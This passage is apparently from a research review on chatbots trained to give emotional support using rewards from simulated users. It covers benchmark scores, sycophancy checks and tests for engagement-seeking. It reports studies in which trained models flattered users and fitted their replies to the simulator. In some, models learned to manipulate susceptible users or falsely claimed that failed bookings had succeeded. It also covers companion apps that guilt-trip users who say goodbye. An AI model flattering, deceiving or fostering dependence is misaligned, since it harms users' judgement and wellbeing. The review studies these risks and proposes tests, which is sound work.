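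The setting most likely to differ is the model that plays the user. Zhu's team used SAGE's default settings with DeepSeek-V3. Wei's team writes that it used DeepSeek-V3 only in training, and it names the scoring models for its other automatic benchmarks but not for SAGE. In Huang's tests, changing the simulator moved the score of untrained Qwen2.5-7B by up to 24 points and RLVER's by up to 18. Both shifts are smaller than the 38-point gap, so a second setting probably differs as well.

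The prompt is one possible explanation, since an instruction to cheer up a friend may suit SAGE's characters better than a neutral one. Another is whether Qwen3-8B reasoned before replying, which is optional. In the RLVER experiments, the versions that reasoned first scored 4 to 18 points higher. "DeepSeek-V3" could also mean either of two releases, from December 2024 and March 2025. As chatbots, they scored 37.6 and 54.4 on Zhang's leaderboard, and they may differ as much when they simulate the user.

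Putting both papers' scores in one table would make Zhu's trained model, at 28.7, look far worse at comforting people than Wei's untrained one, at 53.9. The same problem affects the comparison between Wei's work and RLVER. By Wei's score, Qwen3-8B is a much stronger starting point than RLVER's Qwen2.5-7B (13.3), but by Zhu's score of 16.3 the two are nearly equal. RLVER-style training added 18 points in Wei's tests, against 66 in the original, possibly because Wei's test was easier and left less room for improvement.

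Published scores can disagree even when the baselines match. *MICA* reports an EMPA score of 58.2 for its trained Qwen2.5-7B, but the copy that Huang's team trained scored 28.1 under Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model EMPA was built around. The untrained model scored about 16 in both papers, so the training is the more likely cause of the gap. *MICA* let conversations run to 15 turns, while Huang's team describes a set-up with eight, which would leave less time to learn how early replies help later in the conversation.

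So SAGE scores from different papers can't be compared unless the simulator, its release, the prompt and the reasoning mode all match. Comparing gains over the same untrained model is safer but still imperfect, because a model that starts at 54 has less room to improve than one that starts at 16.

### How to run the check

A developer can carry out the check in a few days:

1. Choose two simulated users from makers whose models had no part in writing the training data, supplying rewards or picking the final version. Keep the training simulator as a third.
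2. Run the untrained and trained models on the same 100 scenarios with all three, using one prompt, one reasoning mode and one turn limit. Repeat each test three times.
3. Add several strong models that never trained on any of these simulators. If their scores hold steady while the trained model's score falls, the trained model had fitted its simulator.
4. Compare the gains separately for each type of scene or hidden intention, because an average can hide a loss in the support scenes.
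5. Test on at least one benchmark with different characters and scoring rules. A new model that plays SAGE's characters still follows SAGE's rules about which replies please them.
6. Publish the settings, including the exact release of each model.

One test takes 2,000 calls, at ten turns per conversation and two calls per turn. The 18 tests of the untrained and trained models take 36,000 calls, about a seventh of the simulator calls in one EIBench training run. Each extra reference model adds at most 18,000 calls.

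The check can't detect an error that all the judges share, so agreement among them doesn't show that they are right. In tests with *MICA*, three judges from different companies scored the same EMPA conversations. They gave different amounts of credit but mostly in the same direction, with a similarity of at least 0.78 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. That probably explains why changing the judge in training made so little difference to the final model.

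In Zhu's experiments, the two simulators' rankings of the chatbots correlated more strongly with each other (0.93) than with the ranking from human volunteers who played the same users and compared chatbots (0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The volunteers ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash first and second, while Qwen3-Max ranked them fourth and eighth, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fifth and tenth. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the Gemini models often used phrases such as "let's figure this out together", which people seemed to value more than either simulator did.

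Huang and colleagues write that using three judges makes their results depend less on any one evaluator but doesn't remove the risk that the judges share cultural assumptions about good support. Companies train their models on much of the same text and tune them to please similar users. If those models all treat agreement as kindness, a policy that has learned to tell the student her parents are entirely to blame could pass every test on the list.

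## Testing whether the model merely agrees and reassures

If all the judges favor agreement, switching judges won't reveal that bias, so a developer also needs to test directly whether the model merely agrees. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model fits its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear. In emotional support, it usually takes the form of reflexive validation.

### When agreement pays

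If the reward is how the simulated user feels after a reply, agreeing raises it whenever that user likes agreement. In RLVER, whether the user likes agreement depends on their hidden intention. Of the 500 training characters, 123 want to hear that they did nothing wrong or want praise for something they did. Another 127 want someone to listen or to share their feelings. The remaining 250 want advice, an analysis of the incident or of other people's motives, or help in reflecting on it. Agreement therefore doesn't give the user what they want in half of the practice conversations.

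This mix weakens the incentive to agree without removing it, because the policy isn't shown the user's intention. Suppose siding with the user gains 6 points per reply with the first group and 3 with the second, and loses 2 with the third. The average is 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 points, so a policy that agreed with everybody would still gain points. A policy that worked out what each character wanted would score higher, and training should favour it if the model can learn the distinction. The real numbers depend on how strongly the simulated user objects to misplaced agreement, and RLVER's standard user often accepted general encouragement that didn't meet its goal.

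The instructions also never tell the simulator to consider whether the reply is true, or fair to the person the character is complaining about. The background story describes the causes of the conflict, but the simulator uses it to predict the character's reaction. So a character who caused the quarrel but wants to be told they didn't will reward the chatbot for falsely saying so.

### How RLVER's replies changed

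Wang and colleagues tracked which support strategies their policy used during training. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the strategies in each reply, using five groups: praise, deep empathy, helping the user vent, advice, and analysis of the problem. The team also calculated each strategy's "contribution", the average change in the emotion score after replies that used it.

At the start, nearly every strategy lowered the score, including the empathetic ones. Praise and deep empathy then became much more common, and their contributions turned positive. In the PPO model with thinking, the frequency of deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53, while the PPO model without thinking reached only 2.1. The paper labels these figures as proportions of turns, but they are probably uses per conversation. Advice stayed below 1.1 in every run, and its contribution in the PPO model with thinking rose from about −4 points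 to above zero.

The team also scored each version of the model on two scales, one from solutions (−5) to empathy (+5) and the other from structured (−5) to creative replies (+5). The untrained model scored −4.50 on the first and −3.33 on the second. After training, the two models with thinking scored about +4 for empathy. The PPO one also moved from bullet points towards freer prose.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward steered the policy from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. They regard advice and analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward discouraged. Advice that used to annoy the simulated user came to please it, and they take this as a sign that the model learned when to offer advice. That inference is reasonable, since better timing would have this effect.

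But a policy that had only learned what the simulated user rewards would produce much the same curves. The same simulator supplied both the reward and the contributions, so a strategy that flatters well will show a high contribution. The "deep empathy" group also includes self-disclosure that agrees with the client's view, which the labelling guide illustrates with a supporter who says they would probably explode on the spot in the user's place. A rise in that group could mean that the model understood people better or that it took their side more often.

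The scarcity of advice is also odd because half of the characters want help with thinking or acting. The training prompt may partly explain it, since it told the model to cheer up a friend or grow closer to them. The style scale can't settle the matter, because it puts solutions and empathy at opposite ends. A chatbot that offered plenty of both would score in the middle, so a score of +4 suggests that the policy largely gave up solutions for empathy.

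The two readings predict different results for different characters. If the policy mainly learned to agree, its gains should be largest with characters who want to hear they are blameless and smallest with those who want to reflect or hear criticism. The curves pool all the characters, so they can't show this difference. The standard test set has only 11 characters of the first kind and 25 of the second. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 11, so only a gap of 20 points or more would be convincing. A developer would need several hundred new scenarios, which a language model can write cheaply.

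### A user who did not want agreement

The emotion score can also fall after agreement, as it did with the illustrator in the conversation published by Wei and colleagues. When she was angriest and wanted the chatbot to admit that her partner was self-absorbed, the model with RLVER-style training told her that she was right and that he had ignored her by choice. It then added its own insult, and her score fell from 40 to 10. The untrained model, which kept suggesting that she put her own needs first, did better, with a final score of 45.

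The reward worked as hoped here. When the model sided with the simulated user against her partner, it missed what she needed and lost 30 points. So the simple worry that an emotion reward always favours agreement is wrong.

The case is less reassuring about the policy, which took her side when she pushed even though it had been trained on this kind of score. Agreement may have been rewarded often enough with other characters to become the model's default under pressure, or it may have misjudged one difficult user. We can't tell which from one example. If this character had wanted to hear that she was blameless, the same reply might have earned a high score.

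### Boundary scenes and what they measure

The Defence scenes in EIBench test a related skill, because the user demands something the chatbot should not give. Zhu and colleagues ran 15 existing models through 64 of these scenes, with Qwen3-Max playing the user. All 15 scored below zero, so on average the user ended in a worse state than at the start. The best score was −2.4, for Qwen3-Max playing both roles, and the worst was −21.4, for Qwen3-8B. The table compares some of these models with versions of Qwen3-8B trained by the two teams.

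| Model | Support scenes | Defence scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +56.5 | −14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +49.0 | −9.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +39.3 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | −43.3 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLVER-style training | −34.3 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, dual loop | −27.6 | −6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on EIBench | +43.5 | +0.2 |

Of the 15 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at comforting but among the weaker at holding a boundary. In the dialogues Zhu and colleagues sampled, some models repeated the rule with little comfort or explanation, and others wrote long, polite replies that never addressed the complaint.

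RLVER-style training raised Qwen3-8B's Defence score by 19 points, about twice its gain in support scenes, even though the training used only support conversations. On its face, this is good evidence against the worry that the model merely agrees, because a policy that had learned to give way should do badly when the task is to refuse.

The Defence score depends only on the user's anger and trust, so it doesn't record whether the chatbot refused. In the published prompt, the simulator receives the user's profile, the current scores and a label for the type of scene, but not the chatbot's profile, which sets out the limit the chatbot is meant to keep. A chatbot that explains the refund policy kindly and leaves a customer somewhat calmer might score 0.3, while one that simply pays her could satisfy her completely and score 1.

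Another published scene shows the gap more clearly. Lin has fallen out with Sam, who belongs to the same group of friends. Late at night she messages her closest friend, played by the chatbot. She wants the friend to agree that Sam was out of line and to drop Sam from the weekend plan. The friend knows that Sam's mother is in hospital, has promised not to tell, and has heard only Lin's side. A good reply would comfort Lin without condemning Sam. But the simulator is given only Lin's side and her goal. If the chatbot agreed to drop Sam, Lin would get what she wanted and her anger should fall. If it revealed the illness to calm her down, the simulator would have no instruction to penalize the broken promise.

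In the paper's example of successful training, a customer asks for a full refund 35 days after a purchase with a 14-day limit and threatens to post bad reviews. The untrained model recites the limit at every turn and scores −0.81. The model trained on EIBench asks what went wrong, learns that a feature was missing, promises to report it, offers credit for the wasted time, and scores +0.38. Zhu and colleagues count this as a solution within the policy. It is certainly better service, but the credit is also a partial concession, and the score would have been no lower if the agent had no authority to offer it.

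The rise from −21.4 to −2.6 could thus come from refusing more gently or from refusing less. Someone could find out with little work by reading the 128 Defence transcripts, 64 each from the untrained and trained models, alongside the chatbot's profile and marking whether it kept, bent or abandoned its limit. A language model given the same profile could do a first pass. EIBench's human testers were asked to consider the goal of the scene as well as their own feelings, so their verdicts may partly reflect whether the chatbot gave up its limit, but the published ranking combines all four types of scene and doesn't show Defence separately.

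### Users who push for validation

Deeraj S K and colleagues put RLVER models under more direct pressure with hostile simulated users. Their Adversarial Empathy Benchmark, from May 2026, has six types of hostile trajectory. They compared two RLVER models with two untrained Qwen models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each with and without thinking. If the conversations were evenly divided, each of the eight conditions had 60.

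The PPO model with thinking had a final emotion score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size, but it did not track the user's emotional state significantly better. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected users' hidden intentions 47 per cent more often.

Like the Defence score, the high final score doesn't show whether the model merely agrees with users. A user who demands unconditional validation may end the conversation content because the model was calm and perceptive, or because it gave them the validation. The benchmark penalises formulaic replies, which should catch "You're not alone" but not a fluent, specific reply that gives in to the user. Better detection of hidden intentions doesn't settle the question either, since a model needs that skill both to help people and to flatter them precisely.

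The scores are also surprisingly high for a test with hostile users. An untrained seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 13.3 out of 100 with SAGE's ordinary users in RLVER's own tests, and the best RLVER model scored 59.6 with SAGE's stricter users. The two benchmarks may use their scales differently, but hostile users who end at 0.761 with an untrained model don't seem hard to please.

### Does warmth itself cause the problem?

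The wider dispute is about models trained to sound warm by any method. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite replies from ordinary chats in a warmer style, then trained models on the rewritten replies. They instructed the rewriting model to preserve every fact while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, as a trusted friend would. RLVER's training prompt sets a similar tone. Ibrahim's team found that the warmer models were less accurate and more likely to agree with users.

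In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data could be responsible. Long chats differ from the short factual questions in the tests, and further training on one kind of text can erode skill at another. They therefore trained models on three versions of 15,870 conversations, one with the original replies, one with uniformly warm replies, and one with a tone chosen to suit the topic. They then built a set of 4,803 examples that matched the subjects of the tests, in only the warm and topic-dependent versions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters.

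| Further training | Maths | Truthfulness | Honesty under pressure | Doesn't adopt user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 74% | 50% | 3.7% |
| Chats, original tone | 25% | 65% | 34% | 4.2% |
| Chats, always warm | 41% | 65% | 42% | 3.6% |
| Chats, tone by topic | 30% | 68% | 70% | 5.3% |
| Matched data, always warm | 38% | 74% | 27% | 3.7% |
| Matched data, tone by topic | 41% | 71% | 42% | 9.6% |

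The second row supports the reply. Training on the original chats, with no added warmth, did at least as much damage as training on the warm version on every measure except the last, where all the scores are tiny. A drop after warm training therefore doesn't by itself show that warmth caused it.

On the matched data, by contrast, the always-warm version was worst at honesty under pressure, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pushes it to. The same happened with the other two models. Qwen3-8B scored 22 per cent after warm training and 51 per cent when its tone varied by topic, and a DeepSeek model scored 55 and 62 per cent. Warm training also left all three models less honest than before. The matched data had no neutral version, so the study can't show how much of the fall comes from warmth alone. Still, these results fit the paper's detailed conclusion, that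 warmth should depend on context, better than they fit its title.

The last column is weak evidence on whether warmth makes models more sycophantic. In this test, a user states an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research and asks the model to choose an answer. Before any further training, Llama picked the user's side 96 per cent of the time, so it could hardly get worse. The column gives the share of answers that did not take the user's side, and the difference between 3.7 and 3.6 per cent is one answer in 900. The topic-dependent training did raise this share to 9.6 per cent, probably because its data included examples of firmly correcting the user.

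Shi and colleagues also ran the closest available test of how an empathy reward affects honesty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 500 steps on PERM's empathy-cycle reward.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | After empathy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling replies (out of 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Honesty under pressure | 26% | 20% |
| Factual recall | 35% | 29% |
| Doesn't adopt user's opinion | 3.6% | 3.1% |
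| Truthfulness | 77% | 77% |

Empathy rose and honesty fell, as critics of training chatbots to be warm would expect, but the evidence is weak. The honesty test has 125 items, and the fall of about eight correct answers could be chance. Factual recall fell by about 30 questions out of 500, which is less likely to be chance. The sycophancy result depends on a difference of four or five answers. All these results come from one training run whose reward graded single replies, so they may not predict what happens when a simulated user scores a whole conversation.

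Distress alone may not make a model more likely to agree with the user. When Shi and colleagues added a sentence of sadness, anger, joy or desperation to each question, the models became slightly less likely to adopt the user's opinion, usually by less than three points. But those sentences were unrelated to the opinions, whereas the student who has failed her exam is upset about what she wants the chatbot to agree on.

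### What agreement does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) is closer to emotional support than tests that use political opinions or moon-landing hoaxes. In its experiments, people got advice about interpersonal conflicts from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also trusted it more, rated its replies as better and said they were more likely to use it again. These effects appeared across a broad population, so they don't seem to be limited to vulnerable or inexperienced users.

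The people in these experiments preferred the advice that made them less likely to mend things, so any reward built on the user's feelings risks favoring such advice. Even a simulated user that predicted their ratings perfectly would pass this preference on to the policy. Developers who train on ratings from real users face the same problem, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable.

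An exploratory analysis in the same paper suggests a mechanism. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to raise that person's point of view. Developers can count both in saved transcripts without asking how anyone felt. The two counts need to stay separate, because the reply that told the illustrator her partner had ignored her by choice was entirely about him but did not include his perspective.

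A stronger test would have both parties to a quarrel consult the same chatbot. In one conversation a simulated user plays a woman whose sister won't answer her calls, and in another it plays the sister, who has her own account of why. A separate judge, given the facts of the case, records whom the chatbot blames each time. Comforting both sisters is good support, but telling each that the other is entirely at fault is reflexive validation, even if the final scores are high. Testing one model before and after training on both sides of 100 quarrels takes 400 conversations, or at most 8,000 simulator calls at ten turns each. The main measure is how often the chatbot blames the absent person, and whether training on emotion scores raises that rate.

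## Testing for engagement-seeking and emotional dependence

A chatbot could treat both sisters in a quarrel fairly and still serve them badly by seeking engagement. It might ask a new question whenever one of them tries to say goodnight, or gradually become the only listener either of them turns to. Tests for agreement can miss this behavior because longer use and deeper attachment build over a whole conversation or over weeks, while reflexive validation can show in a single reply.

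### Where a reward could teach it

RLVER's training prompt lists a closer relationship as one of the policy's goals, which steers training towards intimacy, although the reward gives no credit for length.

The way conversations end is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues' rules don't let a character leave to call a friend after feeling somewhat better, so the policy isn't trained to let someone go. If a developer added such exits and kept the final emotion score as the reward, the policy would be rewarded for keeping people in the conversation. If a woman left with a score of 70, the policy would receive 0.70, but two more excellent replies could raise that to 0.90. Deng and colleagues' planner had the opposite incentive, because each turn without success reduced its reward by 0.1.

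EIBench rewards closeness directly, because half of each turn's reward comes from a relationship score, which measures the user's willingness to trust the chatbot and keep talking. A reply that raises this score by 8 points and leaves the user's sadness unchanged gets a reward of 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, the same as a reply that lowers sadness by 8 points and leaves the relationship score unchanged. A chatbot that promises a lonely user it will be there every night might therefore get as much reward as one that relieves the user's loneliness.

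Zhu and colleagues limit this incentive by capping the final score at a realistic target, so closeness beyond that target adds nothing to the score. The turn rewards have no such cap, but centring stops them from raising a conversation's average credit. Trust is a legitimate part of support, but the relationship score rises in the same way whether the user trusts the chatbot in addition to her friends or instead of them.

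*Echo-N1* (2025) trains a companion on the sum of two rewards, one for empathy and one for a "captivating, human-like conversational style". *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains on signals from real users instead of simulated ones. Positive feedback rose in live tests, but the method also gave the model ways to game that feedback. The paper proposes retention and engagement as future training targets, which would explicitly reward prolonged use.

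The proactive criteria in Huang and colleagues' rubrics could discourage dependence by giving credit for helping the student plan a talk with a friend. But their benchmarks measure empathy, not whether the trained model directs people towards friends or keeps them talking to it.

### Learning to single out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known controlled experiment on training with users' approval, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, an algorithm that needs only a good or bad label for each conversation instead of a comparison between two replies. After each round of training, the updated model held more conversations and received new ratings.

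The experiment had four settings with 28 variations and about 128,000 opening situations. Depending on the setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist, booked travel, advised on risky choices or answered political questions. When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded and agree with extreme opinions.

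The team then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these users' backgrounds to suggest that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

Even a small group of susceptible users can affect what a chatbot learns. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement raises their chance of giving a thumbs-up from 0.2 to 0.9 but lowers everyone else's from 0.8 to 0.1. Encouraging all users would change the average by 0.02 × 0.7 − 0.98 × 0.7 = −0.67, while encouraging only the susceptible ones would raise it by 0.014. That gain is tiny, but it doesn't lower other users' ratings, so training can produce this behavior if users' backgrounds reveal who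 is susceptible.

The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked customers out of the trip. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed almost no difference when 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

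These results concern users' approval. Williams and colleagues didn't measure whether the model tried to keep anyone talking, and the therapy conversations lasted one turn. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. The ratings came from simulators whose instructions made some users reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can find and exploit dependent users if it is rewarded for their approval, but not how often real users would approve of such behaviour.

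*Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, a 2026 follow-up, tested the idea on RLVER's own characters. It trained models with different shares of simulated users who wanted to hear that they were blameless, from 0 to 50 per cent. It then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, using the community's verdicts to determine who was at fault. For every ten percentage points of such users added in training, the model cleared at-fault posters 3 to 4 percentage points more often. A model trained without such users cleared them as often as it had before training.

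When the users' goals were hidden during training, the model became more lenient with everybody, including people who asked it to be honest. When the goals were stated, the model endorsed validation-seekers at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. This reconciles the study with the 2024 result, where the backgrounds revealed who was susceptible. People at risk of dependence may also reveal it, for example by telling a support chatbot that they have nobody else. But this experiment measured only endorsement, so extending its findings to attachment is conjecture.

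A study of real people's preferences offers firmer evidence that training on ratings can encourage attachment. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. The team had used those ratings to train versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. In blind conversations, people preferred the trained versions to the original, and these versions were more sycophantic, more verbose and more inclined to seek a relationship. GPT-4o, playing the same participants, reproduced the overall ranking of the models but matched individual judgements poorly, and its conversations developed differently from the human ones. A simulator that ranks chatbots correctly may therefore still misrepresent how attachment develops.

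### Ratings and retention in real products

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the clearest public case of user ratings contributing to a harmful change in a widely used chatbot. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

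OpenAI finished rolling out the new version on 25 April. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. Before launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but automatic test results were good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision.

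In its trials with small groups of users, OpenAI looks at usage patterns as well as ratings and preferences. A model that kept people talking for the wrong reasons could look like an improvement on usage. OpenAI already had research on emotional reliance but hadn't made it part of its pre-release checks.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to those checks, treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an opt-in trial phase. It later had clinicians grade replies for emotional reliance. OpenAI's first explanation of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The episode is good evidence that user ratings can push a model towards agreement, although OpenAI changed several things at once. It is weaker evidence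 about engagement-seeking, which OpenAI didn't report measuring.

Companion apps show that behaviour more plainly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit in which five of six major apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, including guilt and hints that the user would miss something. These tactics increased engagement in a general-population sample. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested whether such tactics work through curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment, reasoning that they could prolong a chat without making it more pleasant.

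If a chatbot's guilt-tripping reply to a goodbye annoys users but keeps them in the chat, training on an emotion score would discourage it, while training on a retention score would reinforce it. Gentler ways of keeping users, such as affectionate messages or a promise to always be available, could raise both scores, in which case training on emotion would be more likely to produce them than guilt-tripping.

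### What a month of use does to people

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the largest early trial of everyday chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, they asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

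People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less at the end of the month, even after the analysis adjusted for their starting levels. The coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), 0.10 for dependence (1 to 5) and −0.05 for socialising (0 to 5). If these are per minute of daily use, as the paper's plots suggest, ten extra minutes a day were associated with about one more point of dependence and 0.3 more points of loneliness. The average participant used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 27.7.

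The team didn't randomise how long people talked, so these links don't show that heavy use caused the harm. People having a bad month might have turned to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the small average falls in loneliness and socialising came from the chatbot or from the season.

The randomised comparisons were less alarming. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, but voice users were 0.11 points less dependent after adjusting for time. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less dependence. A design that lengthens conversations therefore doesn't always increase dependence, which is a reason not to use length alone as a test.

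In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) also asked participants at the start and end of the trial whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Among those who had personal conversations, the preference for people fell by 10.3 per cent and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Preferences changed little among those who had non-personal conversations. The personal-conversation group had scored lower on dependence than the open-ended group, so the two measures seem to capture different things. Stated preferences may not match what people do when they next need help.

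These effects may also fall mainly on a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues.

In a later experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to build five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. A steering vector is a pattern added to the model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens one trait. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.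 All but the last two rows use scales of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

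People grew to like the warmer chatbots less, but their attachment didn't fade and their health was no better. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. When the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional topics, there was one more for every 11 people. These findings are based on people's own reports over four weeks, so they are early signs of dependence, not a diagnosis.

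Moderate relationship-seeking had the strongest effects, and the most extreme version put people off. The median model released in 2025 was already only slightly below the moderate level. Rewarding a policy for people's immediate feelings would therefore not push it to become extremely clingy, and the version that pleased users most would also make them most attached.

This is awkward for emotion rewards because RLVER and EIBench score one conversation with a stranger, which is when relationship-seeking looked best in this trial. Giving weight to longer-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised to do, would correct for the fading novelty. But a company that measured satisfaction by whether people came back could reward the attachment that remained after the novelty faded.

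Other daily activities can be habit-forming too, however. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily use of Replika, a companion app, with a non-AI activity. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises what appears to be the same trial, in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

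None of these trials compared training rewards. Fang's team used ChatGPT with different instructions, and the steering experiment changed a model's internal activity directly. The trials suggest what may happen to people who talk to a relationship-seeking model, but they don't show whether a particular reward produces such a model.

### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured engagement-seeking in a model trained on simulated users' emotions. The published tests from Wang and colleagues and from Zhu's team don't cover it. Among the audits, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* comes closest, but it counts endorsements rather than engagement-seeking. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) observes that evaluations of earlier supportive systems don't test whether a model reinforces reassurance-seeking or encourages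 passivity over repeated conversations. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator covers only a single conversation.

A stock phrase of RLVER's direct-reply models, "I'm here for you", may be a small sign of engagement-seeking. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives a language-model judge a checklist of "engagement hooks", which counts similar phrases, such as "I'm always here for you", as attempts to present the chatbot as a permanent emotional resource. But "I'm here for you" is also an ordinary way to comfort someone, and nobody has counted how often the models said it before and after training.

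### A test before and after training

A developer could test for engagement-seeking by comparing a model before and after training, using the same prompt and simulated users who sometimes need to leave. In each scenario, a program picks a turn from the third to the seventh, and on that turn the user says she has to go, regardless of her mood. She leaves after the next reply unless it gives her a reason to stay.

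| Measure | What to count | Warning sign after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | Turns after the user first says she has to go | More turns |
| Invitations to return | Requests to report back, guilt about leaving, promises of constant availability | More invitations |
| Referrals to other people | Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or professional, and help with doing so | Fewer referrals |

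The judge could take its first list of invitations from *EUDAIMONIA*, which makes an exception for users who asked for a chatty companion. Interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) suggest further items. One participant's companion constantly asked for reassurance that she loved it. When another's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. The test should therefore include users who mention a supportive friend or parent, so the judge can record whether the chatbot encourages that contact or competes with it.

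Using automatic classifiers, Fang and colleagues found that ChatGPT suggested social activities in about 15 per cent of its text messages and mentioned the value of human connection in 23 per cent. These rates are a starting point for judging referrals, but they depend on the topics people discussed, so the model's rate on the same scenarios before reinforcement learning is a better baseline.

No single measure is enough. A conversation may run longer because a user finally said what she was afraid of, and a chatbot with a high referral rate may be useless because it refers everyone elsewhere at the second turn. The worrying pattern is more turns after a goodbye, together with more invitations to keep talking and fewer referrals. Two people should also label a few hundred replies without knowing which model wrote them, to check that the judge doesn't treat every warm phrase as an attempt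 to keep the user talking.

Averages could hide the effect that Williams's team found. If training raised a model's rate of hooks from 10 to 90 per cent with only 2 per cent of users, the overall rate would rise by just 1.6 points. Each scenario should therefore run twice, once with a user who has friends and once with a user who says the chatbot is the only one she can talk to. The test then compares how much training changed the model's behaviour towards each user.

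A rise in hooks from 10 to 20 per cent of conversations would be only about two standard errors with 100 scenarios per model, but about four with 400. Running 400 scenarios with two kinds of user, two models, ten turns and two simulator calls per turn takes 32,000 calls. Because the users are simulated, their willingness to stay is only a guess, so the counts of what the chatbot wrote deserve more weight than the number of extra turns.

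EIBench's scoring formula has a separate weight for the relationship. To test whether this part of the reward increases hooks, a developer could train one model with the published reward and another with that weight set to zero in the final score and the turn rewards. Training Qwen3-8B for 250 steps at seven minutes each takes about 29 hours per model. If hooks increased only in the first model, the relationship reward would be the likely cause. If they increased in both, the emotion score and the prompt would be the next things to check.

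## Testing with people

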